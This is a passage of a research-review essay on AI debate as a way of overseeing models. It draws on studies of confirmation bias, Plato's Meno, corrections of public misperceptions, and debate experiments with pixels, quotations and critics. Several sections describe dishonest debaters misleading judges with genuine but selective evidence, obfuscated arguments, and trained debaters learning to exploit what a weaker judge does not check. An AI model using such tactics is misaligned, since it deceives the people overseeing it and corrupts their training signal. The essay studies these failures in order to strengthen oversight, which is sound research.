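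An example with invented weights shows the effect. Suppose the first set averages 54, and the participant chooses "above 50". The second set then averages 42, so the true average of the two is 48. A participant who gives the first set a weight of 0.5 and the contradicting second set only 0.3 will estimate 50 + 0.5 × 4 − 0.3 × 8 = 49.6. The estimate has moved towards the evidence but is still 1.6 too high.

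People who do this may still see the evidence. *Confirmation bias through selective readout of information encoded in human parietal cortex* (2025) tested whether a choice makes the brain register later evidence less accurately or only changes how people use it. The brain recordings supported the second explanation. This problem differs from a student misreporting which coin landed first, and a clearer view of the result would not necessarily fix it.

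Confidence seems to make confirmation bias worse. Rollwage, Loosen and colleagues (2020), in *Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias*, used magnetoencephalography, which records the magnetic fields that brain activity produces, to study people after they made a decision. When people were highly confident, their brains processed evidence that agreed with the decision more strongly, and the researchers could not detect any processing of evidence against it. Highly confident people were therefore less likely to change their minds. This is the reverse of hypercorrection, in which confident people are the most likely to accept a correction.

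People who can choose what to look at also favour their first answer. In *Humans actively sample evidence to support prior beliefs* (2022), participants made a simple visual choice and then spent more time sampling evidence that supported it. This biased sampling affected their next choice only when they controlled the sampling themselves. Debaters decide most of what a judge sees, which might reduce this bias, but a judge who can ask questions or pick which passages to read would be exposed to it again.

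Favouring an earlier choice is sometimes reasonable. If that choice rested on good evidence, later evidence against it is more likely to be noise, and *Moderate confirmation bias enhances decision-making in groups of reinforcement-learning agents* (2024) reports simulations in which a moderate bias improved decisions. The bias is unlikely to help when a judge starts with a misconception, because the first choice is then worse than a guess.

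### When a commitment should help

The two sets of experiments differ most in how clear the evidence is. People who answer a trivia question and then read the correct answer have almost no room for doubt, while people who see a second set of noisy numbers have plenty.

As a rough calculation, suppose a judge is 90% sure of a wrong answer, which is odds of 9 to 1 against the truth. The judge then sees a result that is 1,000 times more likely if the truth holds than if it does not. A judge who gives the result full weight ends up 99% sure of the truth. Giving it half weight means using the square root of 1,000, about 32, because independent pieces of evidence multiply. That judge still ends up 78% sure of the truth.

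Now suppose instead that each debater offers one ambiguous piece of evidence that favours their side by 10 to 1. A fair judge would stay 90% sure of the wrong answer, because the two pieces cancel out. A judge who gives only half weight to the piece that contradicts their belief would treat it as favouring the truth by about 3.2 to 1, and would become 97% sure of the wrong answer. Equally good arguments could therefore make a committed judge more confident in the wrong answer.

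If confidence wiped out contradicting evidence completely, as the brain recordings of Rollwage and colleagues suggest, even the first judge would not change their mind. Hypercorrection shows that people do accept corrections when the answer is definitive and uncontested, but in a debate the opponent will contest it. An honest debater should probably ask for a commitment only when there is a result that the judge can confirm alone and that the judge's old idea cannot explain, like the balls of equal size. Theobald and colleagues cite research by Bonawitz and others in which children with a strong belief gave it up only when they could not explain the evidence away.

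How much a person has at stake probably matters too. In the laboratory, participants commit to a prediction by pressing a button in private, and they face no consequences for being wrong. A tentative guess can be enough to improve learning. Brod, Hasselhorn and Bunge cite Kornell, Hays and Bjork (2009), who found that people learned new material better after guessing, even though nearly all the guesses were wrong. Later experiments suggest that guessing helps only if people see the correct answer soon afterwards.

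None of these experiments tested people who had defended their predictions in public. Such people have a reason beyond the evidence to keep defending them. Interactive lecture demonstrations partly avoid this problem because the lecturer does not grade the prediction sheets. A judge could similarly write down a private forecast of one result, such as the number a check will produce, without announcing which debater is right. If the forecast is wrong, the judge has made a small mistake and does not have to take back a verdict.

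Finally, one answer is easier to correct than a whole theory. Theobald and Brod distinguish a single false belief from a flawed mental model, in which many false beliefs support one another. They chose a misconception that children could replace with one rule because they did not expect a more complicated one to change in half an hour. They also describe earlier research in which children kept believing that weight determines how much water an object displaces, despite repeated evidence and an explicit explanation. Even the children who learned the rule had not learned why some objects float, which depends on both weight and size.

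## Wrong guesses corrected in one sitting: Plato's doubled square and estimates of public figures

A debate has to fit the prediction, the result and the change of mind into one sitting. About 2,400 years ago, Plato described a lesson that does this in the *Meno*. In one conversation, Socrates gets a boy to state a wrong answer about a square, shows him that it is wrong and leads him to the right one. Researchers have since put the same questions to modern students. Others have asked people to estimate a public statistic, such as the share of immigrants in the population, and then shown them the true number, which takes even less time.

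### The boy and the square

Socrates wants to convince Meno that people recollect truths their souls already know rather than learning them from teachers. To demonstrate this, he calls over one of Meno's slaves, a boy who has never studied geometry, and says he will only ask the boy questions. Socrates draws the figures in the sand, according to a note in W.R.M. Lamb's translation (*Plato in Twelve Volumes, Vol. 2*, 1924).

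The first square has sides of 2 feet, and the boy works out that its area is 4 square feet. A square with twice the area would have 8 square feet. When Socrates asks how long its side would be, the boy says it will clearly be double, or 4 feet.

Before testing this answer, Socrates asks the boy to confirm it and makes the question more precise. He says he means a figure with equal sides and an area of 8 square feet, not an oblong. Doubling only one side of the first square gives an oblong of 2 by 4 feet, which also has an area of 8 square feet. Without this clarification, the boy could have said afterwards that he had meant the oblong. The boy says he still believes the side is double.

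Socrates then draws the square with sides of 4 feet. It contains four squares the size of the first one, so its area is 16 square feet, and the boy agrees that this is four times the original area. The doubled square must have an area of 8 square feet, which is between 4 and 16, so its side must be between 2 and 4 feet long. The boy guesses 3 feet, but that gives an area of 9 square feet. When Socrates asks again which line would give the right area, the boy says that he does not know.

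The boy can check that both guesses are wrong without trusting Socrates. He can see four copies of the small square inside the large one, and he can count that a square with sides of 3 feet contains nine one-foot squares instead of eight. The children who found their hats at room temperature suspected a draught, but the boy has nothing similar to blame for the mismatch.

Socrates compares the effect to the shock from a torpedo, a fish that stuns with electricity, and argues that the shock did the boy good. Earlier, the boy would have told anyone who asked that a square with twice the area has sides twice as long, and he would never have looked for an answer he thought he already had.

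The boy could not have found the right length by more guessing of this kind. As McGill University's *Plato's Meno* explains, the side is √8 feet, about 2.83, and no whole number or fraction equals it. Socrates tells the boy that he can point to the line if he would rather not calculate.

Socrates then puts four copies of the first square together, which makes the 4 by 4 square again. He draws a diagonal across each copy, so that the four diagonals enclose a tilted square in the middle. Each diagonal cuts its copy into two halves, each with an area of 2. The tilted square consists of four of these halves, so its area is 8. Its side is the diagonal of the first square.

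The boy contributes less here than before. Socrates draws the diagonals himself, and when he asks how large the tilted square is, the boy says he does not understand, so Socrates breaks the question into smaller ones about how many halves there are. The boy had worked out for himself that 4 feet and 3 feet were wrong, but the right answer came from Socrates.

### The same questions 2,400 years later

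Goldin, Pezzatti and colleagues (2011), in *From ancient Greece to modern education*, turned the conversation into a script of 50 questions. One of the team describes the experiment in *Neurosciences and the human person* (Battro, 2012). Each of the 58 participants, who were high school and college students, talked alone with an experimenter and had pen and paper to draw with. The experimenter asked the questions Socrates had used to expose the boy's mistake only if the participant made exactly that mistake.

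On 28 of the 50 questions, every participant gave the same answer as the boy. On the questions the boy got wrong, the vast majority made the same mistake, although they could have given any number. A colleague who repeated the experiment in Shanghai told Battro that Chinese students answered in much the same way.

By the end of the conversation, participants had drawn the doubled square with the diagonal as its side. The experimenter then asked them to double a square of a different size. The blog post *Socratic method tested* (Now Without Hesitation, 2011) quotes the paper's finding that 57.1% of the adolescents and 32.4% of the adults got this wrong. With 58 participants, these percentages fit 12 of 21 adolescents and 12 of 37 adults. That would be 24 failures, or 41%, a little below the "almost 50%" in the paper's summary.

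Less than half an hour earlier, these people had made a prediction, seen that it was wrong, and followed an argument for the right answer. Their later failure surprised the researchers, and Battro compares it to physics students falling back on old ideas about force.

### How much the questions gave away

Socrates insists that he is not teaching the boy anything, but many of his questions contain their own answers, such as whether four times four is sixteen. Battro notes that the boy mostly had to say yes or no. When 58 people all agree with statements like these, it shows that they can do simple arithmetic and are willing to follow the conversation, but it is little evidence of whether people in ancient Athens and modern Argentina reason about squares in the same way.

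Their shared mistakes are better evidence, though not equally good. Nobody had mentioned 4 feet when participants first gave the side of the larger square, so this answer probably reflects a real misconception, although the phrase "double in size" might have encouraged it a little. The questions did more to prompt the guess of 3 feet, because participants had just agreed that the side was longer than 2 feet and shorter than 4, and 3 is the only whole number in between.

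The question about a new square tests whether the boy understood the argument he agreed to. Someone who agrees to every step of the diagonal argument but can't double another square has accepted the steps without being able to use them. A debate judge could do the same. A debater who asks a chain of easy questions will get a lot of agreement, and a dishonest one could hide a false step among them. But a judge would also hear from an opponent, whereas nobody defends doubling the side after the boy gives up that idea.

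The blog's author, who is interested in how law schools use the Socratic method, does not think the experiment proves the method ineffective. The participants had no chance to practise, and the experiment does not show that plain instruction followed by drills would have worked better. Socrates also expects the boy to need practice. He tells Meno that the boy's new ideas are like a dream, and that the boy will know them properly only after being asked the same questions many times in different forms.

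### The lesson in a classroom

Goldin, Pedroncini and Sigman (2017), in *Producing or reproducing reasoning*, adapted the conversation for a whole class and compared it with no lesson. They tested 81 teenagers at two sessions of a summer science camp in Patagonia. The 41 at one session had a 40-minute lesson with 23 questions and wrote down their answers, while the 40 at the other spent the time on a quiet activity. Because the teacher could not see what each student had written, she told the class that many people think the side should be 4, then drew the square to see what happened. Every student gave a wrong answer both the first and the second time she asked for the side.

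Afterwards, both groups had three minutes for each of nine drawing problems. The first was to double a 2 by 2 square, the same size as the one in the lesson. In the class that had the lesson, 57% solved it, and nobody in the other group did. The 57% excludes nine students who could not answer the last question of the lesson. If they count as failures, only about 18 of the 41 students, or 44%, learned to double the square.

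The other eight problems tested how far the idea carried over. Four, such as drawing a square half as large, could be solved with the diagonal, while the rest, such as drawing a rectangle twice as large, did not need it.

| Students | Correct on diagonal problems | Correct on other problems |
|---|---|---|
| No lesson | 11% | 53% |
| Lesson, failed to double the square | 17% | 56% |
| Lesson, doubled the square | 63% | 69% |

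Students who could double the square could usually apply the diagonal elsewhere too. Those who could not did no better on the diagonal problems, to a statistically significant degree, than students who had not had the lesson. Goldin and colleagues grouped the students by their results, so the successful ones may have been better at geometry to begin with. But the groups' scores on the other problems did not differ significantly, which is some evidence against this.

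The lesson made a clear difference on one of the problems that did not need the diagonal, drawing a square four times as large. The solution is the 4 by 4 square that had proved the first guess wrong. The researchers think students remembered it because the teacher had drawn it twice. If so, some students who did not learn the correct answer still remembered the square that proved their guess wrong.

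Neither experiment included people who learned about the diagonal without guessing first, so neither can show what the wrong guesses contributed. They show that a conversation of 20 to 40 minutes can get nearly everyone to see that a guess was wrong, but only about half to understand the right answer. Goldin and colleagues advise teachers to ask a nearly identical question right after the lesson. Carro and colleagues checked some of their debate judges in a similar way.

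### Remembering a figure and believing it

A judge often cannot count squares. If the disagreement is about how many people in a country were born abroad, the judge has to rely on a published figure. In an estimate-then-reveal experiment, people state the figure they expect and then see the official one. Three things can follow, and each can happen without the next:

- **Remembering:** they can repeat the true figure later.
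- **Correcting the belief:** they accept that it is true and give up their own estimate.
- **Changing the judgement:** they revise an opinion that seemed to depend on the estimate.

Someone who thinks a third of the population is foreign, and wants less immigration for that reason, might remember a survey's figure of 12% but think it was wrong. Another person might accept the 12% and still want less immigration. The hypercorrection experiments mostly measured memory, so they could not distinguish either of them from someone who had changed their mind completely.

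The best evidence that predicting helps concerns memory and understanding. Kim, Reinecke and Hullman (2017), in *Explaining the Gap*, had people draw the data they expected on a chart before seeing the real data. They modelled this on "You Draw It", a *New York Times* series of interactive charts in which readers draw a line and then compare it with the actual one. The gap between the lines shows readers where their prediction was wrong and by how much. People who saw their predictions next to the data recalled and understood the data better.

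This kind of prediction can also help with new cases. In *Imagining Replications* (Hullman, Kay and colleagues, 2017), people drew the results they would expect if someone repeated an experiment. This made them better at predicting how the results of experiments they had not seen would vary. Many participants in the *Meno* experiments, by contrast, failed to apply what they had learned to a second square.

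People do not always believe a figure that contradicts them, even when it is presented well. In *Data Through Others' Eyes* (Kim, Reinecke and Hullman, 2017), some participants saw both the data and what other people had expected. Those whose wrong expectation matched the others' trusted the data less and were more likely to keep that expectation. An honest debater who shows the judge a figure faces a similar difficulty, because the opponent can agree with the judge's first estimate. The boy could still trust his 16 squares, since he can count them again.

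People who accept a correction may accept only part of it. Political scientist John Sides writes in an article for Good Authority that he and Jack Citrin found Americans put the foreign-born share of the US population at 28%, when it was 12%. In a later experiment, they and Daniel Hopkins asked people for their estimates before and after showing them the correct figure. Estimates fell by 6 percentage points among people who saw the figure and by 11 points among people who were told explicitly that their own estimate was wrong, according to results reprinted in Hot Air's *Americans vastly overestimate the number of immigrants* (2018). If both groups had also started at 28%, their estimates would have ended at 22% and 17%, still well above 12%.

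The larger fall suggests that pointing out the mismatch between a person's own estimate and the right number helps more than publishing the number alone. A debater could point out such a mismatch only if the judge had given an estimate first.

### Changing the opinion

In *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration*, Hopkins, Sides and Citrin (2019) tested whether people who learned that there were fewer immigrants than they thought would also feel differently about immigration. There is good reason to expect this, since some theories of prejudice hold that people feel more threatened by a minority the larger they think it is. In seven survey experiments over 11 years, each with a nationally representative sample, they showed correct information about the number of immigrants to a randomly chosen group and not to the others. The information did not consistently change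 people's views of the effects of immigration, or whether they wanted more or less of it.

Perhaps the number of immigrants is the wrong fact to correct, and people care more about what immigrants do. Rovelo, Hyde and Landgrave (2026), in *Why Does Corrective Information Have a Muted Effect on Immigration Attitudes*, gave Americans correct information about how much Mexican immigrants use welfare, which is closer to a common complaint. It too had little effect on attitudes. Their title points to two explanations. One is motivated reasoning, in which people judge evidence by whether it suits what they want to believe. The other is shifting goalposts, in which people who lose one reason for an opinion move on to another. A working-paper version mentions one notable exception to the general pattern, a 2020 study by Haaland and Roth.

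Asking for a prediction first does not seem to solve the problem. In *Pushing the (Visual) Narrative*, Heyer, Raveendranath and Reda (2020) studied how a story told through charts about a controversial subject affects people's attitudes. Asking people what they already believed, and showing it alongside the data, made the charts better at conveying information but had little effect on attitudes.

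Michael Ranney and his colleagues were more optimistic. Their procedure, EPIC, stands for "estimate, prefer, incorporate and change". A person estimates a figure, says what they would prefer it to be, sees the true figure and then states a preference again. Garcia de Osuna, Ranney and colleagues used it with 92 undergraduates at Berkeley to study opinions about abortion. The researchers hypothesized that one relevant and surprising number can change how a person thinks about an issue, because people give more weight to evidence than to conjecture. In other experiments, the group found that such numbers can change beliefs. But opinions about abortion often rest on moral or religious grounds, which a number does not address.

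The second preference is also hard to interpret. Suppose someone thinks that 100 of every 100,000 people in a country are in prison and would prefer 50. The true figure turns out to be 400. If the person now prefers 200, the number has changed a lot, but they still want to halve the prison population. If they say 50 again, they now want to release seven prisoners in eight instead of one in two. So the researchers have to compare each preference with the figure the person had in mind at the time to tell whether the opinion changed.

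### What the opinion rests on

Someone may keep an opinion after a correction because the figure was never the reason for it. People who dislike immigration may guess a high number because they dislike it, and then correcting the guess would not remove the dislike. The figure may also have been only one of several reasons, alongside wages, crime, culture and fairness. Someone who loses one of these reasons can sensibly keep the opinion, although to others this can look like shifting the goalposts.

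The boy's belief about the square had no such supports, and the drawing directly contradicted his claim that the double square has a side of 4 feet. AI debates are usually about questions with a true answer, so they should be closer to the square than to immigration policy, but the result the judge predicts can still be only weakly linked to the verdict. In the prime-counting debate, a judge who finds that 91 is not prime no longer has a reason to believe the dishonest debater's total. If the debate were about whether a law had reduced crime, the judge might predict the crime rate wrongly, accept the correct one, and attribute it to something other than the law.

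Before revealing the result, an honest debater could try to settle how the figure bears on the verdict by asking the judge what figure they expect and which verdict they would give if it turned out to be much lower. EPIC records a person's estimate and opinion, but not what the person thinks should follow if the estimate is wrong. A judge who answered that question in advance could still find a new reason for the old verdict, but would have to abandon a written answer to do so. If the judge says beforehand that no figure would matter, the debater knows to look for a different result to show.

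## AI debates in which the judge can check part of the evidence

The judge in an AI debate usually has only what the debaters write, unlike the boy in the *Meno*, who could count the squares himself. Researchers have tried giving the judge evidence to check, such as a pixel from a hidden picture, a sentence from a hidden story or a test case for a piece of code. This often helps, but the same experiments show that a debater can mislead a judge using only true evidence.

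### Pixels from a hidden digit

Irving and colleagues included a small experiment of this kind in their 2018 proposal. Two AI debaters see a picture of a handwritten digit, but the judge, a simple image classifier, does not. One debater names the correct digit and the other names a wrong one. They then take turns revealing one pixel at a time until the judge has seen four or six. They choose which pixels to reveal but cannot alter them. The judge then decides which of the two digits fits the pixels better.

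The researchers had trained the judge to recognise digits from a few randomly chosen pixels. The debaters chose their pixels with a search program that tried 10,000 continuations before each move. For each picture the liar could try all nine wrong digits, and the honest debater had to beat every one.

| Pixels revealed | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, liar can change the claim | Debate, liar names a digit first |
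|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

When the dishonest debater could change its claim, it won if the judge chose any wrong digit, so it could argue for whichever one best fit the pixels. Making it name a digit first raised the judge's accuracy by about 26 points with four pixels and 15 with six. This gain came from holding the dishonest debater to a claim, whereas in prediction-first teaching it is the learner who commits.

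When a lying debater still won, it had usually claimed that a 5 was an 8 or that a 4 was a 9. Irving and colleagues think this happened because debaters could reveal only pixels that were part of the pen stroke. An honest debater therefore could not disprove an 8 by revealing empty background where an 8 has a stroke.

Random pixels are also a weak comparison, since nobody chose them to help the judge. A later forum post, *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, describes a version with a consultancy, where one agent names an answer and picks all the evidence for it. The judge saw four of the 36 blocks in each picture. If the judge had learned only from random blocks, the consultant could fool it with real blocks from the picture. As the consultant got better at choosing blocks, its answer was right less often, by 3 to 23 percentage points across six sets of pictures. Debate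 was much less affected when its agents got better at choosing blocks, though it did hardly better than averaging the judge's guesses over every possible random choice of blocks.

The experimenters then trained the judge on the blocks that the agents chose, and debate lost its advantage. With digits, when the judge knew which digit the agent had claimed, the consultant's answer was right 94.4% of the time, compared with 94.1% in the best version of debate. In a game this simple, a judge that has learned how agents choose evidence to win can allow for it without an opponent's help, so debate mainly protected judges that had not learned this.

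Irving and colleagues also built a version for people, who argue about whether a picture shows a cat or a dog. They can say anything, but each may reveal only one pixel per game. Suppose the honest debater says a certain spot is the cat's green eye. If the spot is not green, the liar can reveal it and win, so a liar who leaves it hidden is admitting that it is green. The debaters can establish many facts this way without using up a pixel, because any false claim about a colour would lose the game. The researchers played the game only informally, but found lying extremely hard.

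### Quotations from a hidden story

Quotations let debaters do something similar with text. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, asked judges multiple-choice questions about science-fiction stories they had not read, with one right answer and one wrong one. The debaters had the whole story. One round worked like this:

1. Each debater writes up to 750 characters, of which up to 250 can be quotations from the story.
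2. The website highlights the quotations in yellow, so the judge knows that they are word for word.
3. The judge comments, says how likely each answer is, and either stops or pays a small penalty for another round.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used a program to check AI debaters' quotations against the story. The program marked exact matches as verified and all other quotations as unverified. The researchers told the judges to trust only verified quotations. Each debate had three rounds and at most 900 words.

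| Debaters | Judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (2023) | People | not measured | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | People | not measured | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (2024) | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (2024) | GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |

An AI judge that could read the whole story was right 92.5% of the time, while judges without it started from 48%. Debate closed 28 points of that 44.5-point gap, or about 63%, and consultancy closed 6 points, or about 13%. In the 2023 experiment, human debates revealed only 3.5% of the story on average. Human debate's 10-point advantage over human consultancy was statistically significant (p = 0.04), although the researchers added the consultancies late in the project and did not run the conditions in parallel.

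The two experiments disagree about AI debaters, probably because their models differed in how well they argued. Michael and colleagues' GPT-4 debaters quoted about a third as many new characters per round as the human debaters did, and 35% of what they quoted was repetition. GPT-4 was also bad at lying, since judges were right 87% of the time when an AI consultant defended the wrong answer and only 74% of the time when it defended the right one. Dishonest human consultants fooled their judges 40% of the time.

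Khan and colleagues had their models draft 16 versions of each argument and use the one that another model rated most persuasive. This made debates more accurate and consultancies less accurate. More persuasive debaters gained more when defending the right answer than the wrong one. They also used longer quotations and more verified quotations.

Khan and colleagues were surprised to find that human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could ask questions during the debate. Judges who could ask questions could have used them to steer the debaters towards points the judges were unsure about.

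### How a genuine quotation misleads

A verified quotation shows that the words are in the story, but not that they mean what the debater claims or that the next page doesn't contradict them. Michael and colleagues reviewed the sessions with human debaters or consultants in which the judge decided wrongly. In 52% of the mistaken consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the mistaken debates, the honest debater had the whole story but did not use important evidence from it. In 29% of the mistaken debates, the dishonest debater had exploited a false intuition the judge held. These percentages fit about 24 mistaken debates, so 29% is roughly seven debates.

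An exchange in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) shows how both sides can use the same true sentence. In the story they debate, a machine controls a ship carrying human captives. The question is what the ship's main concern is. The right answer is to deliver the passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer is to deliver them unharmed to bounty hunters. Both writers quoted the machine's remark that its masters would be displeased if the passengers arrived damaged. The writer defending the wrong answer added that wanting captives unharmed is typical of bounty hunters.

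The other writer replied that the story never mentions bounty hunters. If true, this is decisive, but no quotation can prove it. Similarly, no pen-stroke pixel could prove that part of a digit was empty. The honest side can only challenge the opponent to quote a line that mentions bounty hunters. If the opponent can't, that failure is evidence, as is the liar's failure to reveal a pixel in the cat-and-dog game.

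Michael and colleagues' judges also had few mistaken beliefs to correct. In 91% of debates, their opening estimate gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. The researchers note that they did not test judges with strong existing views or confirmation bias. Quotations helped people who did not know the answer, but they may not help people who are sure of the wrong one.

### Evidence with and without arguments

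*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested quotations with and without the arguments that usually accompany them. In the study, 194 online workers had 90 seconds with a long story, too little time to read it. Sometimes they also had short extracts chosen by a writer for each answer, and sometimes they had both the extracts and the writers' arguments. They were most accurate with the extracts and no arguments, and least accurate with only the story.

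The writers in that study did not respond to each other, so the two-turn experiment added counter-arguments. It also gave the judges five minutes per decision and used only the 16 who had done best in a trial. The judges got 74.8% of answers right with extracts but no arguments, 72.8% with arguments, and 72.2% after the counter-arguments. The differences were not statistically significant, so the arguments did not clearly make the judges less accurate, but they didn't help either.

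Khan and colleagues found a similar pattern with AI judges. The judges were most accurate when the experts could give only quotations and least accurate when the experts could give only arguments, because free text made it easier to defend a wrong answer. Khan and colleagues kept both quotations and arguments in their main experiments because the combination is more natural for human readers.

These results do not show that a judge could do without the debate. In each experiment, writers on both sides had chosen the extracts, so the judge still benefited from an opponent looking for contrary evidence. Michael and colleagues' consultants quoted slightly more new text per round than their debaters did, yet judges did worse with the consultants. Judges seem to be helped by genuine evidence from two people arguing opposite sides. An honest debater with 300 words should probably find the right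 piece of evidence, show it, and keep the commentary short.

### Debates with nothing to check

Khan and colleagues warn that their results apply only where debaters can give the judge verified evidence. Without the quotation checker, a dishonest debater could make up a consistent alternative plot, and a judge who cannot see the story could not tell that it was false.

The physics puzzles that Barnes and colleagues used in 2019, such as the one about the ice cube, had no hidden text. But the honest debater could still counter a tempting wrong answer only with explanations.

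A 2020 follow-up report by Barnes and Christiano described a further problem, which they called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater presents a long argument that contains a mistake, but neither debater knows where it is. The honest debater can say that the conclusion is wrong but cannot point to the faulty step, and a judge who checks a few steps will probably miss it. This cannot happen in the prime-counting debate, because the honest debater always knows which half of the range has the wrong count and can direct the judge to it.

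Later experiments gave AI judges everything the debaters could see, so the judges' only disadvantage was being less capable. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Kenton and colleagues that covered mathematics, coding, logic and questions involving images. Debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller in that experiment than when a story was hidden from the judge. According to Carro and colleagues, debate also did not consistently beat having the judge answer directly. In their own experiment, the human judges, who recorded their answers before the debate, did improve after text-only debates.

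*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested AI judges on expert-level exam questions. After a standard debate, the judges were right 49.2% of the time. The two debating models started with different answers, one of them correct, so tossing a coin between the two would do about as well.

They got 62.1% with a different procedure, in which the models look for the crux, the exact point they disagree on, and may adopt each other's answer. But they assume that both models are trying to be accurate, and acknowledge that a dishonest model would be a problem for either procedure. If the models agree, the judge will nearly always accept their answer, so the judge relies on them more than in a debate. The search for the crux is the part that helps an honest debater, because a single disputed premise is easier to turn into something the judge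 can check.

### Counterexamples and tool results

Elasky and colleagues worked with computer programs and with ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that involve working out how one coloured grid turns into another. One model proposes a solution, and the same model, acting as a critic, says whether it agrees and why. A less capable judge, which can see the problem and the solution, then decides whether the solution is correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defends its solution without a critic. No model has to argue for an answer it believes is false.

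They scored the judges with macro-F1, because plain accuracy rewards a judge who approves everything. For each verdict, "correct" and "incorrect", the score is:

F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of times the judge gave that verdict rightly, FP the number it gave wrongly, and FN the number it should have given but didn't. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two verdicts. If 70 of 100 solutions are correct and the judge approves all of them, its accuracy is 70%. Its F1 is 0.82 for "correct" but 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is 0.41.

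The critic helped in three of the five pairings of debater and judge:

| Task | Debater | Judge | Change with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points |
| Programs | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points |
| Programs | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points |

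The first gain was only 7.3 points with a simpler prompt, and the two small changes were not statistically significant. In the three pairings that improved, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before.

The critic did this by giving the judge something specific to check, such as an input for which the program gives the wrong output. A judge can work through such a case without being able to write the program. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the puzzles by itself, but it became a much better judge with a critic's help. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

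Elasky and colleagues found that the critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge treated its objection as a claim to check. Neither condition held in the two pairings where debate made no difference. Once a critic joined, those judges checked solutions less often, by tens of percentage points, and simply summarized the disagreement. With only five pairings, the researchers can't separate the effect of these conditions from that of the models' general ability.

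The second condition matters a lot for a debater who wants to show a verifiable result, because the judge may be able to confirm the result and still not check it. Similarly, Khan and colleagues told their AI judges not to believe quotations marked as unverified, but the judges sometimes believed them anyway.

Khan and colleagues expect debates in other fields to need other tools, such as simulators for mathematics and experimental data for physics. The equivalent of their quotation checker would be a program that the debaters don't control, which runs a debater's code and shows the judge the input and output. The judge could then trust the output without trusting the debater, but would still have to decide whether the code represents the question.

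Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ice cube weighs 90 grams and its bubble has a volume of 20 millilitres. The honest debater calculates that the floating ice displaces 90 millilitres of water and melts into 90 millilitres, so the difference is 0. The dishonest debater says that 20 of those 90 millilitres have to fill the hole left by the bubble, and calculates that the water drops by 20 millilitres. A calculator would confirm both sums. The dishonest debater's mistake is the premise that the melting ice leaves a hole to fill, and checking the arithmetic can't expose it. The judge would need a result that depends on the premise, such as a measurement of the water level before and after the ice melts.

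A tool can also make the opponent unnecessary. In an example from the forum post about the image game, a model could supply an algorithm and a formal proof that it works, and a judge could check the proof without a debate. Tool results are therefore most useful in a debate when they settle one disputed step and leave the rest to argument.

Weaknesses in checking matter more when developers use the judge's verdicts to train models. Approving a wrong solution rewards flawed reasoning, whereas rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward. Carro and colleagues describe two studies from 2026 that trained models this way. In Wells and colleagues' study, training with a weaker AI judge raised accuracy on mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In Kenton and colleagues' study, debate training produced less reward hacking (winning rewards through flaws in the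 scoring) than standard training on an AI's ratings. Debaters trained this way are likely to learn what their judge does not check.

### What the judge can confirm

The judges in the experiments with pixels, quotations and counterexamples were not asked to predict the evidence before seeing it. Michael and colleagues came closest, since their judges gave probabilities for the two answers before the first speech and after every round. But a judge who gives an answer a 70% probability has not predicted what the story should contain if that answer is right.

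For example, a judge who believes the bounty hunters exist could predict in writing that the debater defending this claim will be able to quote a line that mentions them, and then see whether the line appears. Writing the prediction down gives the judge a reason to look for the line, which might also help when judges summarize objections instead of checking them. The table compares what each kind of evidence would let the judge confirm.

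| Evidence | What the judge can confirm | Cost to the judge | What remains a matter of trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revealed pixels | The colour of those spots | Almost nothing | Whether the hidden pixels fit another answer |
| One pixel held in reserve | Any single colour that the debaters dispute | Following the argument to the disputed spot | That the opponent would have challenged a false claim |
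| Matched quotation | That the words are in the text | Reading a few sentences | Whether passages left out change the meaning |
| Short access to the full text | The context of a quotation | 90 seconds to five minutes | Everything there was no time to read |
| Counterexample | That a solution fails in one case | Working through that case | That a solution with no known counterexample is correct |
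| Calculation or program run by an independent tool | That the output follows from the input | Reading the input and output | Whether the calculation represents the question |
| Argument alone | Whether the steps seem to follow | Reading the whole argument | Every premise the judge does not already know |

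## AI debates in which the judge answers first

In the pixel and quotation experiments, judges could check part of the evidence, but few held a belief that it contradicted. In two other experiments, judges recorded an answer before the debate, and many of these answers were wrong, but the judges could not check what the debaters wrote. Much like a student in peer instruction, each judge gave an answer, read an argument and then answered again.

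### Judges who started with a false belief

Carro and colleagues wanted about half the judges to start with a false belief, so they chose ten developments in science and technology that most people know little about, such as nuclear fusion and images of black holes. For each topic they wrote a true general statement and a false one, for example that scientists have captured images of a black hole and that doing so is impossible. They then wrote ten pairs of specific statements per topic and designed the false ones to sound right to anyone who accepted the false general statement.

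The team recruited about 690 people online, asked them not to look anything up, and kept 507 responses after excluding people who failed an attention check or finished too quickly. A judge in the main debate condition went through five steps:

1. Choose between the two general statements.
2. Choose between two specific statements and rate confidence from 0 to 100.
3. Read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each arguing for one of the specific statements.
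4. Answer an uncontroversial question, to show that they had paid attention.
5. Choose between the same two specific statements again and rate confidence.

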